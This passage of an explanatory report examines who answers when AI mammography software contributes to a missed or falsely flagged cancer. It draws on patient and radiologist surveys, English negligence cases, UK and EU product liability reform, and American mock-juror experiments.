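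Better software won't automatically give clinicians more time for these conversations. Sparrow and Hatherley expect that hospitals may use the time saved to treat more patients, because it is easier to count patients than to measure care.

### What patients and clinicians think

Surveys suggest that most patients want several parties to answer for an error. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed patients at an Irish clinic, half of whom had come about a breast symptom. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* (Fransen, Kwee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed men having prostate MRI in the Netherlands. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed women at a screening clinic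 in Texas. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists.

| Survey | Respondents | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 1,534 patients | Radiologist and developer together: 73.7% |
| Fransen and colleagues | 212 patients | Hospital: 76%; radiologist: 70%; developer: 55% |
| Ozcan and colleagues | 518 patients | Everyone: 57.7%; manufacturer: 14.9% |
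| Högberg and colleagues | 47 radiologists | Radiologist, if software assists: 65.9%; if software reads alone: 12.8% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The Irish question was about an error made when a radiologist and software both read the mammogram, and the Texan one was about cancers missed by AI. The Dutch patients rated each party separately, so their figures add up to more than 100%. Only 14.8% of the women screened in Texas took part, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. Still, *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* also reports a preference for shared responsibility in an Italian screening survey, where about 52% held developers and radiologists jointly responsible.

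Many patients want a human reader for reasons other than accuracy. In the Irish survey, 66.1% preferred a radiologist even if AI was more accurate. The Dutch patients were more open to AI working alone, and 52% would accept it if it outperformed radiologists. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by AI, because they expected people to make mistakes and technology not to. Two gave the stronger reason that a software fault could affect many women at once.

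Clinicians often accept responsibility when they make the final decision. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, several cancer specialists said they would be responsible for errors because they have to verify the software's results. That is reasonable if they have the time and information to do so, but the interviews don't show that they do.

The Swedish radiologists' answers depended heavily on how the software was used. When it read images alone, far fewer held the radiologist responsible, and more held the healthcare provider and the developer responsible. Nearly half (48.9%) also considered the software responsible to a fairly high or high degree. This conflicts with Porter and colleagues' view if "responsible" means open to blame, but not if it means having caused the error. The survey was small, and nearly half of the radiologists had never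 used AI in breast imaging.

None of these surveys separated the four senses. A patient who wants the developer held "accountable" may want an apology, an explanation, a safer product or compensation. A better survey would describe a single missed cancer and ask who should provide each of these.

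## Liability: who answers in law

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A patient whose cancer was missed can usually claim compensation in two ways. She can claim negligence, arguing that a person or organisation failed to take reasonable care. She can also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the software was defective, whether or not its maker was careless.

Mandagere writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) that very few cases about harm from AI of any kind have reached the courts, and neither Mandagere nor Berz cites a decided case about software that missed or wrongly flagged a cancer. This may change quickly. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first American lawsuit over CT came eight years after its introduction, while the first over MRI came after only four.

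For now, lawyers reason from older cases. In England, their main guide is a non-binding Legal Statement on AI harms, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice.

### What a patient has to prove in negligence

Under English law, the patient must prove that the clinician or hospital owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby harmed her. The duty is rarely in dispute. She must prove the breach and that it caused her harm on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

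Under the test for breach from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that the opinion must have a logical basis. If every radiologist in a region spent only two seconds on each mammogram tagged "normal", the custom would not protect them unless experts could give a logical basis for it.

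The closest English precedent for a misread image is *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), which did not involve AI. Women developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative. The court first used expert evidence to decide what the slides showed, then found that a competent screener could not safely have called them normal.

Proving harm can be harder than proving breach. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment by about nine months and cut his chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. A woman whose carcinoma grows so slowly that later treatment works equally well may also win little or nothing. Claims are strongest when earlier treatment would probably have made a real difference.

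A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it must compensate patients harmed by it. It can't be vicariously liable for software, because software has no legal personality. But an NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which it can't pass on to a supplier. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. The trust can pay the patient and then try to recover the money from the developer, preferably under a contract that provides for this.

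### Claims against the maker

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it was written for physical goods. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce thinks pure software will fall outside the Act. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with AI built in might be covered. The Act could therefore cover a network built into a mammography machine but not the same network running on a hospital's server.

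The patient can still sue the developer for negligence. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. Since nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, a court would probably look at how the developer chose the training data and tested the results.

Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) urges the government to address this gap. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes treating software and AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), where proof is exceptionally difficult, the manufacturer would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that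 the product was defective. The Law Commission expects to report in late 2027, and any change in the law would come later.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, however the maker supplies it. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

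The patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

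The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The patient has three years from learning of the harm to claim, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. The longer limit could matter for a slow-growing carcinoma.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many were behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where a state hasn't yet written the directive into its law, a patient can't simply rely on it against a private company.

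National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and several other states are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, while Finland's draft does not include it. Claims against hospitals and clinicians remain under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

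### The clinician dismisses a correct flag

Suppose software outlines a small mass, the radiologist dismisses it, and the woman is later diagnosed with an invasive carcinoma in the same place. In a claim over that dismissal, experts would have to say whether responsible radiologists might have done the same. The flag alone proves little, because radiologists often dismiss flags, as they did in GEMINI.

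A clinician has a good reason to depart from an AI tool's advice if the finding is unchanged since the last mammogram, but a general dislike of AI is not a good reason. Berz argues that she should be able to give a clinical explanation for her decision if a body such as NICE has endorsed the tool and it is working within its intended scope.

The woman must also prove that a recall would have led to a diagnosis. This is easier if the software marked the right place, which it often failed to do in the London arbitration study.

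If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is liable for her mistake. It may also be at fault itself if it gave her too little time. The maker has a good defence because its software found the cancer.

### The software and the clinician both miss the cancer

A "normal" result from software doesn't excuse a radiologist who overlooks an obvious mass. If the mass was so faint that many careful readers would have missed it, a claim against her will probably fail. Berz considers it reasonable at first sight to rely on an endorsed system, but less so if the clinician ignores the manufacturer's instructions or other evidence, such as a lump. An American radiologist who relied on Transpara's output alone, contrary to the FDA's condition, would be in a weak legal position.

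The claim against the maker may be stronger here. A company that knows of the eye-tracking experiment with NHS readers can foresee that cancers missed by its product will sometimes mislead radiologists, so it is harder for the company to argue that the human check was a complete safeguard. Its defence would be stronger if it had clearly warned hospitals about the kinds of cancer the product tends to miss.

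A missed cancer does not by itself prove that the product was defective. Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can reasonably expect software to find every cancer. If the company promised a sensitivity of 90% and the software achieves it, missing one cancer in ten is consistent with that promise.

A patient in Britain could therefore lose against every defendant. The radiologist may have relied reasonably on the software, the maker may have taken reasonable care, and strict product liability may not apply. Clyde & Co advise claimants in this position to consider whether the developer or supplier is the right defendant, but the outcome of such a claim is still uncertain for stand-alone software.

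### A false flag leads to a needless biopsy

Doing a biopsy that finds no cancer is usually not negligent, because clinics do biopsies when imaging can't settle the question. The radiologist could be liable only if no responsible colleague would have acted on the finding, for example if it was plainly calcium in a blood vessel. The clinic could also be liable if it failed to explain the biopsy's risks and the alternatives, and the woman would have refused if she had known about them.

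A claim against the maker over a false alarm faces a similar problem to one over a missed cancer, because every product raises some false alarms. A sudden doubling in their number would be better evidence of a defect.

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. Most women recover quickly from a needle biopsy, so compensation would be small compared with the legal costs. The new European directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, but ordinary anxiety while waiting for a result would probably not qualify. A claim is more likely to be worth bringing if a false result leads to unnecessary surgery.

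This imbalance gives clinicians a reason to follow doubtful flags, because a missed cancer can lead to an expensive lawsuit and a needless biopsy rarely does. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher quoted in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, says that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and further tests.

### Nobody looked

If software clears a patient and no clinician examines the image, there is no reader to sue, so the claim is about the decision to use the software this way. The hospital or screening programme would have to show that it chose a suitable product and threshold, followed the conditions of use and monitored the results.

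A service that departed from guidance and missed a carcinoma would need a very good explanation. This could happen if it skipped the clinician's review that NICE wants for patients with black or brown skin, and DERM wrongly cleared one of them. Berz adds that patients may be entitled to know if a system is less reliable for a group they belong to. This applies when the weakness is known, and a lack of data may not be enough.

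A patient's claim is much harder to win if everything worked as planned. A trust whose programme had a miss rate as low as AITIC's could argue that the risk was small and that the hours saved did more good elsewhere. Berz compares such arguments to *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball injured a passer-by but the court did not expect the club to stop playing. The trust's non-delegable duty prevents it from blaming its supplier, but the patient would probably still have to show that somebody had failed to take reasonable care.

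She has a better case if the software has a hidden weakness. Suppose it finds 90 of every 100 cancers on most mammography machines but only 66 on one make, a gap similar to the one in the Swiss study of ProFound AI. On that make it misses 34 cancers instead of 10, so the weakness accounts for 24 of the 34 misses, or about 71%. A woman whose cancer was missed on that make could argue that the weakness was more likely than not the cause. If the software still found 85 of every 100 cancers on that make, the share would be 33%, and this argument would fail.

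English courts are reluctant to decide individual cases on such figures alone. Berz notes that judges have considered a "doubling of risk" test but want sound, complete data and other evidence of what happened. A court applying the new European directive might instead presume the causal link, so the directive could help patients most in this case.

### Is there a duty to use better software?

A clinician might also face a claim for not using AI. Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in the *Arizona Law Review* in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require their use in some areas of diagnosis. They saw benefits in this but warned that doctors might come to rely too heavily on machines, and they wanted the law to keep physicians meaningfully involved.

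Berz, writing about English law, disagrees that better statistics alone create such a duty, for several reasons:

- Software that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor being sued.
- Clinicians usually can't judge whether the test data resemble their own patients.
- Better results overall can hide worse results for a minority.
- A doctor has to be able to give reasons for a decision, and a high accuracy figure doesn't explain an individual result.

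In Berz's view, a duty to use a tool arises only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and clinicians have enough information about its limits. A duty to follow a particular result also requires that the clinician can understand, in clinical terms, why the software produced it.

The Legal Statement is somewhat closer to Froomkin's position. According to Clyde & Co, it gives the example of a radiologist who could be criticised for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours, especially if they had no logical reason to avoid it. English courts have already used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

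Berz is right that an individual radiologist shouldn't have to judge a neural network from its published accuracy. But some of these objections are weaker for breast screening than for medicine in general. MASAI compared radiologists who used software with radiologists who did not, so its result doesn't depend on the software beating a particular doctor. Human readers may also do worse for some groups of patients. And explanations of individual results are a poor basis for a duty, since highlighting can make a wrong result more convincing.

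In practice, the two positions may lead to the same result. Strong trial evidence tends to lead to endorsement, and widespread use then changes what responsible radiologists do. An NHS radiologist is unlikely to be negligent today for working without software that her programme has not adopted. Her risk of liability would be greater if the programme required the software and she switched it off without a reason.

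### American claims and mock jurors

American malpractice claims have similar elements, but a lay jury usually hears experts from both sides and then decides whether the doctor was careless. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that physicians remain liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and that hospitals can share the liability. In the same article, the law professor Brian Sheppard says that software companies usually have little risk of being held liable.

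Patients can still sue a maker under state product law for a faulty design or an inadequate warning. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed such claims against the maker of a device that the FDA had cleared as similar to an existing one. Most cancer software is cleared the same way. But a maker can often argue that its duty was to warn the physician, who then made the decision. Courts also have not settled whether stand-alone software is a product.

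Sheppard and Baird belonged to a team led by the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein that tested how jurors might respond to AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment. Members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a chest cancer (682). In the cancer case, the patient died after a delay in treatment. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

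| What participants learned | Cancer | Brain bleed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| AI also missed it | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 56.4% | 34.0% |
| AI found it | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 73.1% | 48.8% |

The radiologist's legal position was clearly worse when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, but it changed little when the AI had missed it too. Stating the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the effect was only six or seven percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

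In screening, far more than half of flags are false, so a juror who learned the true figure might be more sympathetic to the radiologist than one who heard 50%. But jurors in a real trial would see the image. A tumour can look obvious once an expert points it out, and the software's saved outline may strengthen that impression.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of reading matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026). The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI.

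This study did not include a cancer case. It also can't show whether participants cared about the order or only gave the radiologist credit for looking twice. In the Milan experiment, reading first hardly reduced how often wrong advice misled radiologists, so reading first may protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients. In both of Bernstein's experiments, individuals made a quick judgement without deliberating as a real jury would.

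AI advice might influence medical experts as well as juries, and German judges rely heavily on experts appointed by the court. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians and about 2,560 American and German adults to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. All three groups rated the doctor as less reasonable for rejecting AI advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. The physicians' average ratings, out of 7, were 5.3 for rejecting the advice and 6.0 for accepting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, ratings were similar whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice.

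The study concerned treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about reading images, but it suggests that replacing jurors with medical experts would not remove the penalty for rejecting advice that proves correct.

### What to record after a disagreement

Professional guidance on recording a disagreement with imaging software is hard to find. British doctors have a general duty to record relevant findings and decisions, which naturally covers a decision to dismiss a serious flag. Dental Protection, part of the same organisation as Medical Protection, has published an AI framework with a part called RECORDS, but the framework is for dentists.

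Lawyers give more specific advice. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who consult a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Berz wants clinicians to record how they accepted, modified or set aside an AI result. For a mammogram, a useful record would include the software's version, score and marks, whether the radiologist had already given an opinion, and a short reason for dismissing any flag. Radiologists could choose common reasons from a menu, because they don't have time to write out an explanation for every false alarm.

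Missing records can count against a defendant who had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused to draw an adverse conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Mandagere reports that courts may take a similar approach if a developer should have logged certain data, or if a professional should have recorded why an AI result seemed reliable.

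Hospitals also differ in what records they keep. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some store the software's findings permanently with the images. This can help a patient prove that the software found her cancer, but it can also help a radiologist who recorded a sound reason for dismissing the finding. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping system logs is too short for either purpose.
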